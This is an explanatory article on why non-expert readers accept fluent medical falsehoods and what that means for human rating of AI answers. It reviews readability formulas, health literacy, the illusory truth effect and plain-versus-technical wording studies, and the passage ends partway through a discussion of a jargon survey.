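# Why fluent medical falsehoods get past non-expert readers, and what this means for human rating of AI answers

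## What a non-expert reader can and cannot check in a medical text

Health misinformation is false or misleading text about illness and treatment. Most people who read it, whether in leaflets, on web pages or, increasingly, in AI chatbots' answers, have no medical training. Psychologists and health researchers have long studied why lay readers believe it. Their findings also matter to companies that build AI systems, because these companies often pay people without medical training to judge a model's answers.

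Two short sentences contain most of the difficulty:

> Antibiotics kill bacteria, not viruses.
>
> Antibiotics kill viruses, not bacteria.

The upper sentence is true and the lower one is false. They use the same five words, grammar and tone, so someone who does not already know the answer cannot work it out from the wording. *Public knowledge, beliefs and behaviours related to antimicrobial resistance and antibiotics*, a 2026 review of research in high-income countries, found that an average of 52% of people across 12 studies wrongly thought antibiotics worked against viruses, with results ranging from 27% to 78%. In 11 studies, an average of 40% thought antibiotics did not work against bacteria. Knowledge is improving slowly. ECDC, the European Union's disease-control agency, reported that 36% of Europeans surveyed in 2009 answered correctly when asked whether antibiotics kill viruses,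 and 43% in 2016.

A surface feature is a property of a text that a reader can see without knowing whether the text's claims are true, such as its wording, length, tone, layout or list of references. The two antibiotic sentences share almost all their surface features. The false one is a plausible error, which is a false or harmful statement that a reader without the relevant knowledge cannot detect from the text alone.

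### What a readability score measures

Researchers who grade medical text for the public often compute a readability score, a number derived from sentence length and word length that estimates how hard a text is to read. Rudolf Flesch, an advocate of plain English, developed the best-known formula in the early 1940s. As Flesch, in *How to Write Plain English*, sets it out:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

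Higher means easier. Flesch put the floor for plain English at 60 and reported averages of 65 for *Reader's Digest*, 32 for the *Harvard Law Review* and minus 6 for the US Internal Revenue Code. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, refitted the same two ingredients for the US Navy so that the result would come out directly as an American school grade. This is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, on which higher means harder:

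Grade level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Each antibiotic sentence has five words and 14 syllables (five in "antibiotics", four in "bacteria", three in "viruses", and one each in "kill" and "not"), or 2.8 syllables per word. Both sentences therefore have a Reading Ease of 206.835 − 5.075 − 236.88 = −35.12 and a grade level of 1.95 + 33.04 − 15.59 = 19.4. These scores exaggerate how hard the sentences are to read because the formulas were meant for passages, and each sentence is a single line full of long words. The Navy passages averaged 170 words.

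The scores match because the formulas count only words, sentences and syllables, and swapping two words changes none of these counts. Flesch's own example of a very easy sentence, "John loves Mary", scores 92, and so would "Mary loves John". The problem is worse with numbers, because Flesch's rules count any figure as a one-syllable word, so a leaflet that prints 500 mg instead of 50 mg keeps the same score. In a large collection of articles, false text might still be easier or harder on average than true text, for example if quacks wrote more simply than doctors, but that difference would come from the writers and would have to be measured.

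Kincaid and colleagues fitted the Navy version of the readability formula by giving 531 enlisted personnel a reading test and then passages from training manuals with every fifth word missing. A passage counted as ninth-grade material, for example, if half the readers at that level could restore at least 35% of the missing words. The formula predicts that grade level, and fitting it did not require anyone to judge whether the passages were correct, such as the instructions for preheating a weld.

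Both scores are now routine in studies of AI medical text. *Readability of AI-Generated Patient Visit Summaries in Orthopedic Surgery* (2026) used them as its main outcomes, which is reasonable if the question is how hard the summaries are to read. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a 2026 comparison of chatbots' advice on vegetarian and vegan diets, measured accuracy separately and concluded that more accurate answers were not necessarily easier to read.

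A readability score also differs from processing fluency, which is how easy a text feels to read and understand. Fluency depends partly on the reader, but the score is calculated from the text alone. A cardiologist reads "myocardial infarction" easily and a patient may stumble on it, though the syllable count is the same for both. Rhyme, sharper print and having seen a sentence before can all make it feel easier, and the last two do so without changing the score. So an experimenter who lowers an article's grade level has probably made it more fluent for most readers, but has not measured its fluency.

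### Four checks open to any reader

A reader without medical training can still do something about a doubtful claim. Four checks need no expertise:

- Look for contradictions inside the text. If a leaflet gives the daily dose as two tablets at the top and four at the bottom, anyone paying attention can see that something is wrong.
- Compare the claim with what one already knows, from school, from past illness, from a doctor's earlier advice.
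- Ask who wrote it, and whether that source has earned trust.
- Look it up somewhere else.

Looking it up is the only one of these checks that would catch the false antibiotic sentence. The sentence does not contradict itself, and a reader with no opinion about antibiotics and viruses has nothing to compare it with. A reader who holds the common misconception is worse off, because the false sentence agrees with what they already believe, so the true one seems wrong.

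Trust in the source is more useful, since it helps a reader tell a hospital from a supplement shop. But a reader who trusts a hospital's website as a whole will also trust a page on it that gives the wrong dose. This check is even weaker with a chatbot, because true and false sentences could come from the same model. *AI Health Literacy*, a 2026 paper on generative AI in public health, points out that a search engine usually returns several results from several sources, while a language model returns one coherent answer that may look complete even when the user cannot immediately judge its accuracy. Chatbots also tend to leave out the details a reader needs to check a source. In the comparison of diet advice, they often gave no dates or authors for their sources and no evidence for particular claims.

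A reader can catch a false claim about antibiotics and viruses by looking it up, since any decent reference work has the answer in a line. But this takes time, and readers are less likely to think of doing it when nothing in the text has raised a doubt. The second source also has to be sound and independent of the first; ten websites that copied the same mistake are no better evidence than one. Harder questions, such as whether a particular drug suits a patient with two other conditions, may have no one-line answer anywhere, and a lay reader who finds the right guideline can still misread it.

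In practice, people combine these checks with cruder ones. Cusack, Desha and colleagues (2017) interviewed 27 Australian students, most of them about 12 to 15 years old, on how they judged health claims for *A qualitative study exploring high school students' understanding*. None mentioned a formal method of assessment. Several looked for other websites that agreed, or searched the name of the product. They also relied on what the researchers call substitute indicators: good grammar and tidy presentation, a detailed account of how the product works, some mention of side effects, a familiar brand, even a high price. This small sample of teenagers cannot show how common each habit is among adults. Still, a language model routinely supplies good grammar, a mechanism and a paragraph on side effects, whether or not the claim is right.

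Studies of web users have found similar cues. *Vec4Cred* (Upadhyay, Pasi and Viviani, 2022), a paper on automatic detection of health misinformation, sorts them into features of the source, the content and the design, and observes that non-experts mostly cannot assess the reliability of health claims properly. One cue, institutional authority, makes a page more credible to many users, while others distrust a page that seems too official.

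### Health literacy and its levels

The ability to find, understand, appraise and use health information is usually called health literacy. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Health literacy* (2025) defines it in much the same terms. This wording draws partly on *Health literacy and public health*, in which Sørensen, Van den Broucke and colleagues (2012) found 17 competing definitions in the literature and condensed them into one built around those four abilities. The variety of definitions had made results from different countries hard to compare. To catch a plausible error, a reader needs the ability to appraise. Sørensen and colleagues describe this as interpreting, filtering, judging and evaluating information that one has already found, and they treat it as separate from understanding. A reader can therefore understand the sentence "antibiotics kill viruses" without recognizing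 that it is false.

In 2000, the public health researcher Don Nutbeam proposed three levels of health literacy, which Sørensen and colleagues and Cusack and colleagues both draw on. Functional health literacy is the basic reading and writing needed in everyday situations, such as following the label on a box of tablets. Interactive health literacy is the ability to get information from different kinds of communication and apply it when circumstances change. For example, someone with a cold and half a packet of old antibiotics might think to ask a pharmacist whether the antibiotics would help. Critical health literacy is the ability to analyse health information and use it to gain more control over one's own life.

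The critical level protects readers from plausible errors only in part. Cusack and colleagues argue that these skills let people assess a claim directly, without relying on the perceived authority of whoever made it. To do so, a reader needs to know how researchers test treatments, including why trials assign patients at random, what a placebo effect is, and how a relative risk differs from an absolute one. But the antibiotic sentences cite no trial and report no risk, so they give the reader no evidence to assess with these methods. The training may prompt that reader to look for evidence elsewhere. Otherwise, a reader needs to know the particular fact to recognize that a bare assertion is false.

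WHO notes that people who read well and are comfortable with numbers can still struggle when they do not know medical terms or how their bodies work. A law graduate, for example, may have excellent reading skills but not know what a virus is. Measures of health literacy, which either test people or ask them to rate themselves, cover different parts of these skills and knowledge, and a high score on one does not guarantee the knowledge needed to spot a given error.

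### Accepting more and telling apart

When medical statements are easy to read, people may believe more of both the true and the false ones. An experiment showing that people believe more false statements when the text is easy to read would therefore not establish that easy text makes them worse at telling false statements from true ones.

Telling the two possibilities apart requires two rates. The true acceptance rate is the share of true statements a reader accepts. The false acceptance rate, which some papers call the false positive rate, is the share of false statements the reader accepts. Discernment is the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate. The table gives invented results for three readers who each judge 100 true and 100 false statements.

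| Reader | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Discernment | Correct judgements out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 30 | 40 points | 140 |
| Lenient | 85 | 45 | 40 points | 140 |
| Cannot tell | 60 | 60 | 0 points | 100 |

The lenient reader accepts 15 more true statements and 15 more false ones than the cautious reader, so discernment stays at 40 points and the number of correct judgements is the same. The reader who cannot tell true from false accepts both at the same rate and does no better than a coin toss. If the experimenter had shown only the false statements, the three readers would have accepted 30, 45 and 60 of them, and the lenient reader would seem to have a milder form of the third reader's inability to tell true from false.

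Instead of subtracting the rates directly, many psychologists measure discernment with d′ ("d-prime") from signal detection theory. It converts each rate to a position on a normal curve before subtracting, so a gain near 0% or 100% counts for more than the same gain near 50%. On this measure, the lenient reader scores slightly higher than the cautious one (1.16 against 1.05), and the reader who cannot tell still scores zero. Small differences in discernment can therefore depend on the measure used.

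Leniency can do harm even when a reader can tell true from false, since accepting 45 falsehoods is worse than accepting 30 if each could hurt someone. But when a reader cannot tell them apart, their approval gives no information about whether an answer is correct. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the three readers accept answers at the rates in the table, 4.5% of the answers the cautious reader approves are wrong, compared with 5.6% for the lenient reader and 10% for the reader who cannot tell. That 10% is the same as the share of wrong answers among all 1,000.

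### Why AI developers use non-expert raters

AI developers need very large numbers of human judgements, on every subject that users bring up, and doctors are scarce and expensive. So developers use non-expert raters, people without training in the subject whom they pay or ask to judge AI answers. Most users are laypeople too, so a lay opinion on whether an answer is clear or helpful is useful in itself. The ratings feed into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Usually, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities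 fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This basic procedure has no separate check on facts, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, so the raters' mistakes influence the training along with their correct judgements.

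## Repeated and easy-to-read statements are judged truer

Some of those mistakes follow a pattern. People tend to judge a statement truer when they have seen or heard it before, whether or not it is true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and have studied it for almost fifty years, mostly with trivia unrelated to medicine.

In the founding experiment, reported in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) showed people 60 statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, and asked how certain they were that each was true or false. The statements sounded plausible, but few college students would have known whether they were true. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, quote two of them, "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", which is true, and "The capybara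 is the largest of the marsupials", which is false (it is a rodent). Participants rated statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated in every session, and others appeared only once. Over the sessions, participants became more confident that the repeated statements were true, whether or not they were, while ratings of the other statements did not change.

Participants received no evidence about capybaras in the meantime. Ratings of the statements shown only once did not rise over the month, so participants had not simply become more inclined to rate statements as true.

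### Ease without repetition

A sentence is easier to read the second time, which may be why it seems truer. But repetition also leaves a memory of having heard the claim, and that memory could raise belief by itself. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, separated ease of reading from repetition by changing only the colour of the print, which has no bearing on whether a statement is true. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. On the white screen, blue and red print was easy to read, and green, yellow and light blue print was harder. The students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, and the harder-to-read ones about as often as chance.

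The usual explanation has four steps, which Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, and Hassan and Barber set out between them:

1. Something makes the sentence quicker to process, such as an earlier reading or sharp print.
2. The reader notices the ease but usually not where it came from.
3. Long experience has taught the reader that true statements tend to feel easy.
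4. When the reader has to decide whether the sentence is true, the ease counts as evidence in its favour, and the sentence "feels right".

Judging truth by how easy a statement is to process can mislead people, because ease that comes from blue print feels much the same as ease that comes from a coherent argument. Coherent arguments are easier to follow than muddled ones, so that ease is a fair reason to believe them, but print colour has no bearing on truth. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists other irrelevant sources of ease, including legible handwriting, clear audio and a familiar accent.

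The evidence that print colour affects truth judgements is much weaker than the evidence for repetition. Reber and Schwarz found a small effect, about 0.13 standard deviations. In two newer online experiments, Aktepe and Heck (2025, *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*) found no effect of colour contrast on truth judgements. The contrast did make reading easier, since people read the high-contrast statements faster. When Aktepe and Heck pooled their results with the published ones, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

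Repetition may also make statements seem true partly by strengthening links between ideas in memory. The psychologists Unkelbach and Rom proposed the referential theory, in which a statement seems true when its parts are coherently linked in memory. On this theory, each reading of the capybara sentence strengthens the link between "capybara" and "marsupial". The two explanations are compatible, since well-linked ideas are also easier to process. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) trained people to treat ease as a sign of falseness. This was harder when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast, which suggests that the two kinds of ease are not interchangeable.

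### How large the effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies from 1977 to 2025, with 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants. The corrected estimate is g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), where g is the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new statements, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If ratings followed a normal curve, the average repeated statement would score above about 64% of new ones, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. The effect on any one statement is small, but it could add up over thousands of judgements.

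The correction was needed because the literature shows signs of publication bias. Small studies give imprecise results, which should scatter on both sides of the true value. Ye and colleagues found that small studies with null or negative results were scarce, and an earlier review had found that 96% of studies reported a statistically significant effect. So they modelled how the reported effects grew as the studies became less precise, and estimated what a perfectly precise study would find. They also had to fill in many missing standard deviations and correlations, and the estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on how they did so. Most studies had no preregistered plan, but those with a low risk of bias did not give significantly different results. The effect seems real, but smaller than the published studies suggest.

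It also varies a great deal between studies. Much depends on what people are doing when they first meet a statement, as these pooled estimates from Ye and colleagues show:

| At the first encounter, people... | Pooled effect (g) |
|---|---|
| only read or heard the statement | 0.47 |
| did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was | 0.42 |
| judged whether it was true | 0.10 |
| had no sign of whether it was true | 0.43 |
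| had a sign that it was true | 0.70 |
| had a sign that it was false | −0.18 |

The negative figure means that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones when something had marked them as false. How the statements were marked seems to matter. Telling people afterwards which statements were false strongly reversed the effect of repetition, while labelling them had no reliable effect, though both results rest on a few estimates. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

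Judging truth at the outset probably helps because it makes people search their memory for what they know. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, found something similar with opinions. Repetition raised the truth ratings of opinion statements when participants had first sorted them by topic, but not when they had first identified them as opinions.

This matters for how developers word a rater's task. Deciding whether each claim in an answer is correct is like the task in the third row of the table, while picking the more helpful of two answers looks closer to rating how interesting a statement is. These are only analogies, because no experiment in the meta-analysis used people rating AI answers. Ye and colleagues also note that the protection from an early truth judgement seems to wear off after about two days.

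Repetition seems to make readers more lenient, like the lenient reader in the earlier table, but to leave their ability to tell true from false about the same. Ye and colleagues estimated the effect of repetition on judged truth at 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

That result depends on repeating true and false statements equally, as experimenters usually do. If the cautious reader from the same table had previously seen only the false statements, and this led them to accept 10 more of them, discernment would fall from 40 points to 30. So a popular myth can do damage that a balanced experiment would not reveal.

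### More repetitions add less and less

Most experiments repeat a statement only once or twice, but Hassan and Barber showed paid online participants trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. Each time, they asked how interesting the statement was. A week later, 51 people in one experiment and 57 in the other rated how truthful these statements and new ones were, from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful).

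| Showings a week earlier | Average rating, experiment with up to 9 | Average rating, experiment with up to 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

A single earlier showing produced about half of the total rise in truth ratings in each experiment. After nine showings, another 18 added only 0.09 points, which was not statistically significant. Hassan and Barber found that a logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line. On that curve, each doubling of exposure adds roughly the same amount, so each further showing adds less than the one before.

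They used only true statements, partly to avoid leaving anyone with false beliefs. The curve for false statements is therefore an extrapolation, though a fair one, because the effect is similar for true and false trivia. Repetition can also backfire when it looks like persuasion. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper interview repeated one claim about microcredit up to seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but readers also began to suspect that the speaker was trying to persuade them, and this suspicion lowered their belief in the claim.

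### Readers who know the right answer

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised belief in statements even when participants knew the answer. They included statements whose truth or falsity participants were likely to know, and checked what each participant knew. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition mattered only when people did not know the answer, so repeating "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" should not persuade anyone who knows about the Pacific.

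They then asked whether people consult their knowledge or their sense of ease first. In both versions of their model, K is the probability that a person retrieves the right answer, F the probability that the person accepts the statement because it feels easy, and G the probability of guessing "true" when neither happens. For a false statement, the chance of answering "true" is:

Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

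Ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose a reader has a 90% chance of knowing that a statement is false and a 50% chance of calling it true when guessing. Suppose also that repetition raises the chance of judging it true because it is easy to read from 10% to 20%. If readers use their knowledge first, and ease only when they don't know the answer, repetition raises acceptance of the falsehood from 5.5% to 6%. If they rely on ease first, acceptance rises from 14.5% to 24%. Fazio and colleagues' data fitted the ease-first version better.

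That conclusion now looks too strong. Shechter and Klauer, in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025), pointed out that a falsehood could count as "known" in the 2015 study if as few as 60% of an earlier group had answered it correctly. They refined the knowledge-first and ease-first models, which then fitted seven existing data sets about equally well. In a new experiment with 198 online participants, repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for absurd ones. Only the knowledge-first model fitted these results.

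In their other experiment, 126 students in Germany saw a hint before each statement. For example, they might read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not before judging a statement about which aircraft has no engine. Relevant hints made the students much better at telling true from false, but did not significantly change the effect of repetition. Repetition did not increase belief in false statements more than in true ones in either experiment, so there is no sign that it made participants worse at telling them apart.

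Firm knowledge, then, seems to keep belief in a falsehood low and to shrink the boost from repetition, but not always to remove it. Strong opinions do not remove the boost either. Jiang and colleagues showed climate-sceptical claims to people who accepted climate science. Seeing a claim once, 15 minutes earlier, raised their truth ratings by 0.48 points in one experiment and 0.63 in another, on a six-point scale. They still believed claims that matched climate science more than sceptical ones. But the boost appeared even among those most alarmed about climate change, and for claims that participants had classified as sceptical.

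### Health claims

The effect also occurs with health claims, though the evidence is thinner than for trivia. Secară and Opre (2026), in *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News*, cite earlier experiments in which repetition increased belief in both true and false claims about tobacco and COVID-19. Riesthuis and Woods also list COVID-19 information, which Unkelbach and Speckmann tested, among the materials that show the effect. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, report that Vellani and colleagues found it with other health-related information.

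Secară and Opre's own experiment is closer to ordinary reading. For two weeks, 228 people in Romania, mostly young women, read one full-length article a day. Some read only favourable articles about dietary supplements, some only unfavourable ones, some a mixture, and a control group read about space. Those who read only unfavourable articles came to think much worse of supplements (a shift of 1.02 standard deviations), while those who read only favourable ones shifted less in the other direction (0.30).

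But this is weak evidence about repetition. Each article contained new arguments, so readers may simply have learned something about side effects or poor regulation. The researchers also measured attitudes towards supplements, not belief in particular statements. A cleaner test would repeat the same health claims and hold everything else constant, as the trivia experiments do.

### Whether some people are immune

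If some people were immune to repetition, AI developers could try to hire them as raters. Zajdler and Schnuerch reanalysed 32 studies to test how well such experiments measure the effect in individuals. They argue from earlier work that, under a given set of conditions, repetition alone either increases a person's belief in a statement or has no effect. So some people may well be unaffected on a particular occasion. Skill at checking facts does not guarantee immunity, since professional fact-checkers showed the effect in research that Zajdler and Schnuerch cite.

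Finding the unaffected people is harder. An individual's score is the average rating of repeated statements minus the average rating of new ones, and with few statements it is mostly noise. Zajdler and Schnuerch use this formula for the score's reliability, which runs from 0 to 1:

Reliability = γ² ÷ (γ² + 2 ÷ L)

Each person judges L repeated statements and L new ones. The ratio γ is the spread of real differences between people divided by the random variation in one person's answers. The median γ in the reanalysed studies was 0.41. At that level, a reliability of 0.75 requires about 36 statements of each kind per person, and 0.90 requires about 107 of each.

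Many past studies used fewer, which may be why their findings about personality and thinking style contradict one another. It is also unclear whether resistance lasts. One group of researchers measured the same people twice, a week apart, and found little or no correlation between the scores, but they used only 20 statements of each kind and could easily have missed a real correlation. For now, a developer has no good way to identify raters who are reliably immune.

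### When ease is a reasonable guide

Most questions have one true answer and many false ones, so a reader is likely to meet the true answer more often than any particular false one. For this reason, Zajdler and Schnuerch accept that repetition is generally a reasonable cue to truth. A reader with little time and no other information does better by trusting a familiar statement than by guessing at random.

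Probability theory gives the condition exactly:

Odds that an easy statement is true = odds that any statement is true × (share of true statements that feel easy ÷ share of false statements that feel easy)

Suppose that half of all statements are true, and that 60% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones feel easy. A statement that feels easy then has a 60% chance of being true. A reader who accepts every statement that feels easy and rejects the rest would accept 60 of 100 true statements and 40 of 100 false ones, for a discernment of 20 percentage points. That is modest, but it requires no knowledge of the subject.

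The cue fails when false statements feel as easy as true ones. Repetition already makes popular myths feel this easy. About half the people in the surveys described earlier believed that antibiotics work against viruses, so many readers will have heard this claim as often as the truth. A skilled writer can also make false statements easy to read, and so can a language model, which writes a wrong dose as clearly as a right one. If 60% of the false statements now feel easy too, a reader who judges the same way as before accepts 60 true and 60 false statements, and discernment drops to zero.

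This last step is an inference, because the experiments on repetition and print colour used mostly short statements and none compared polished medical falsehoods with clumsy ones. Plain wording also may not have the same effect as sharp print, because changing the wording changes what people read.

Indirect evidence suggests that readers would be slow to adjust. Ye and colleagues found that the illusory truth effect was about the same size whether the statements in a study were mostly true or mostly false. Participants seldom knew the answers, so they may not have noticed how unreliable the material was. Silva and colleagues' participants learned to distrust ease, but only after training that linked it to falseness. Someone who reads a fluent but wrong answer about antibiotics may never find out that it was wrong, and so may never get such training.

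If a model often makes the same mistake, a non-expert rater who compares several of its answers to similar questions may see that mistake many times in one shift, in slightly different words. The rewording would offer little protection, since Ye and colleagues found that repeating the gist of a statement raised belief at least as much as repeating it exactly, though this finding is based on only 16 estimates. If Hassan and Barber's curve holds for false medical claims, much of the increase in the rater's belief would occur by the second time they saw the error.

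## Plain wording against technical wording in medical articles

Psychologists, many of them in Germany, have also tested how the wording of science texts affects belief. Since the early 2010s, they have reported two effects that seem to contradict each other.

Lay readers reportedly agree more with science texts that are easy to understand, and trust their own judgement of those texts more. This is called the easiness effect. They also reportedly trust a text more when its author writes in a scientific style, for example with references and details of method, which is called the scientificness effect. Replacing jargon with everyday words usually makes a text easier to understand but less scientific in style, so the two effects should work against each other.

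### Invented medical claims

*The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012) reports two experiments in which laypeople read arguments for scientific claims. A later paper, *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021), describes the texts. Each text argued for a causal claim about a medical topic. The hard version contained many technical terms, and the easy version translated them into familiar words. The researchers invented the claims so that participants would have as little knowledge or opinion about them as possible. They also varied the kind of support the arguments offered.

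In an invented example, the technical sentence "Beta-lactams inhibit capsid assembly" and the plain sentence "Some antibiotics stop viruses from building their shells" make much the same false claim, but most people understand only the plain one.

After reading the easy texts, participants agreed more with the claims, felt more confident in their own judgement of them, and were less inclined to turn to an expert for help. The 2021 paper describes the effects in this line of research as medium to large, which in psychology usually means about half a standard deviation or more.

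Researchers have offered two explanations. The first is processing fluency, in which an easy text feels familiar and therefore true, as repeated trivia statements do. The second is that a reader who follows a simple account of how a disease develops may conclude that the disease itself is simple, and that a layperson can therefore judge claims about it. Technical terms would then remind readers that there is more to know.

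Readers of the easy version had some reason to feel better able to judge it, since nobody can spot a contradiction in a text they don't understand. But the easy version contained no extra evidence for the claim, and the topic was just as complicated. Readers understood the claim better but still lacked the background knowledge to tell whether it was right.

The claims in the 2012 experiments were fictitious, so agreeing with one was always a mistake. The experiments therefore measured something close to false acceptance, and plain wording increased it. But they included no true claims for comparison, so they couldn't test how well readers tell true claims from false ones. Plain wording may simply have made readers more willing to accept any claim.

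### Real articles from tabloids and medical services

Results from artificial texts may not hold for ordinary journalism. In *When science becomes too easy*, Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017) tested this with published articles. Fradera (2017) describes the procedure in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*. The researchers recruited 73 German adults with varied education and an average age of 34, and gave each a booklet with four scenarios. In each, an imaginary friend had a health problem and wanted to know whether a claim was true, for instance that eating chillies lowers blood pressure.

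Each scenario was followed by a genuine article about relevant research, reproduced word for word but without its source. Two of the four articles came from services for professionals, such as Springer Medizin, which summarize journal papers and keep some of the technical detail. The other two came from the mainstream press, such as the tabloid *Bild*.

Participants found both kinds of article credible, and both strengthened their belief in the claim, but the press articles strengthened it more. After reading the press articles, participants were also more confident in their judgement and less likely to say that they needed an expert, although they reported some remaining doubt. The Times Higher Education article *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* quotes the researchers' suggestion that a simplified account can leave readers feeling they already have a fairly complete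 picture.

Using real articles makes the finding more relevant to everyday reading but harder to interpret, because a tabloid piece and a professional digest differ in more than vocabulary. If the tabloid leaves out a side effect or a failed trial, readers will probably agree more with the claim, however easy the sentences are. Here too, the ratings measure acceptance, so they cannot be used to count errors. The articles reported actual research, so a reader who came to believe the claim about chillies may have been right, and the researchers did not ask participants to separate true articles from false ones.

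### Video summaries and a warning that did not work

Some journals print a plain language summary beside a paper's scientific abstract, for readers outside the field. For *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) chose four published studies in social and political psychology and made two animated videos of each, about two minutes long. A narrator read the plain summary aloud in one video and the abstract in the other. The 179 participants were students at universities teaching in German, and none studied psychology. Each watched either the four plain summary videos or the four abstract videos and rated them from 1 to 7.

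| Statement rated | Plain summary | Scientific abstract | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary is comprehensible | 5.68 | 5.13 | 0.67 |
| The summary is trustworthy | 5.16 | 4.56 | 0.58 |
| I can evaluate whether the study is right | 3.52 | 3.11 | 0.31 |
| I can decide without further information | 3.14 | 2.92 | 0.16 |

The difference in the bottom row was not statistically significant. The difference in the row above it was barely significant, since groups of 81 and 98 people require a difference of about 0.30 standard deviations. Both averages in that row are below the midpoint of the scale, so even people who saw the plain version tended to doubt that they could evaluate the study. The evidence for an effect on trust is stronger.

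Before reading the summaries, 77 of the participants watched another video, four and a half minutes long, about the easiness effect, its causes and dangers, and ways to counteract it. The video had no detectable influence. Average trust was 4.75 among those who had seen it and 4.90 among the rest, a difference well within chance, and the two confidence ratings were nearly the same in both groups. The warning also did not significantly shrink the gap between plain summaries and abstracts. That is the more important test, because a warning that lowered trust in every summary equally would have left the bias unchanged.

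A longer warning might work better. Videos that have reduced other biases often ran for half an hour and used everyday scenarios. Salzmann and colleagues also could not check how attentively people watched at home, and they had planned their sample to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small benefit.

Other attempts to remove the easiness effect have at best partly succeeded. Salzmann and colleagues recount that telling readers a claim was controversial reduced the effect on agreement and on trust in their own decision, but left other parts of it intact. Telling them that the topic was complex helped somewhat. Attributing the text to a source with little credibility did not remove the effect.

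*Watch Out* (Scharrer, Paper and Stadtler, 2022) tested the kind of label that social networks attach to disputed posts. In the experiment, 41 people without medical training read short online texts that argued for fictitious health claims. Some texts were easy and some difficult, and they appeared with or without a notice that independent fact-checkers disputed the content. The notice made readers more sceptical, but they still found the easy texts more convincing than the difficult ones. With so few participants, a modest reduction in that difference would have been hard to detect. Since every claim was false, the experiment could not show whether the notice would also make readers doubt an easy text that was true.

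Salzmann and colleagues measured acceptance of real research, because all the summaries in their video experiment came from genuine studies, while the 2012 experiments measured acceptance of invented claims. Ease raised acceptance in both cases, roughly as one would expect if plain wording made readers more lenient without changing how well they tell true claims from false ones. But the comparison is crude, because the two sets of experiments used different subjects, media and questions. A proper test would show the same readers true and false medical claims in both plain and technical wording.

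### When readers already have an opinion

Invented claims are useful to experimenters because nobody already has a view on them, but many patients and raters have views about medicine. To study people with firm beliefs, Scharrer and colleagues (2021) selected 43 students who were convinced that human behaviour is the main cause of climate change. Each student read four short texts about possible causes. Two fitted this belief and two went against it, and each pair had one easy text and one difficult text. The easy wording made a difference only for claims that fitted the students' belief.

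If this finding carries over to medicine, the effect of plain wording on discernment depends on whether the reader's existing belief is correct. For someone who wrongly believes that antibiotics kill viruses, plain wording would make a text that repeats the mistake more convincing, but not a text that corrects it. It would therefore make that reader worse at telling true claims from false ones, while helping a reader who already knows the truth. A study of 43 students reading about the climate is weak evidence about antibiotics, but the possibility matters because experiments with fictitious claims, about which readers have no prior beliefs, could not detect it.

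### A survey of 1,192 readers

The samples so far have been small. *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock et al., 2019) tested 650 people and also found plain wording more persuasive. Jargon made texts about technology harder to process and readers more resistant to persuasion. Adding definitions did not help, and in a second report on the same participants, people rated the text just as difficult with definitions as without them. A doctor who keeps the jargon and explains each word may therefore get neither the benefits nor the risks of plain language.

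But *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks, 2025) did not find those risks in a still larger sample. In an online survey, 1,192 people read a text with more or less jargon, then rated how far they agreed with it, how certain they were and how much they wanted to consult an expert. These measures are close to the three outcomes of the 2012 experiments. Participants also rated the author's expertise, integrity and benevolence.

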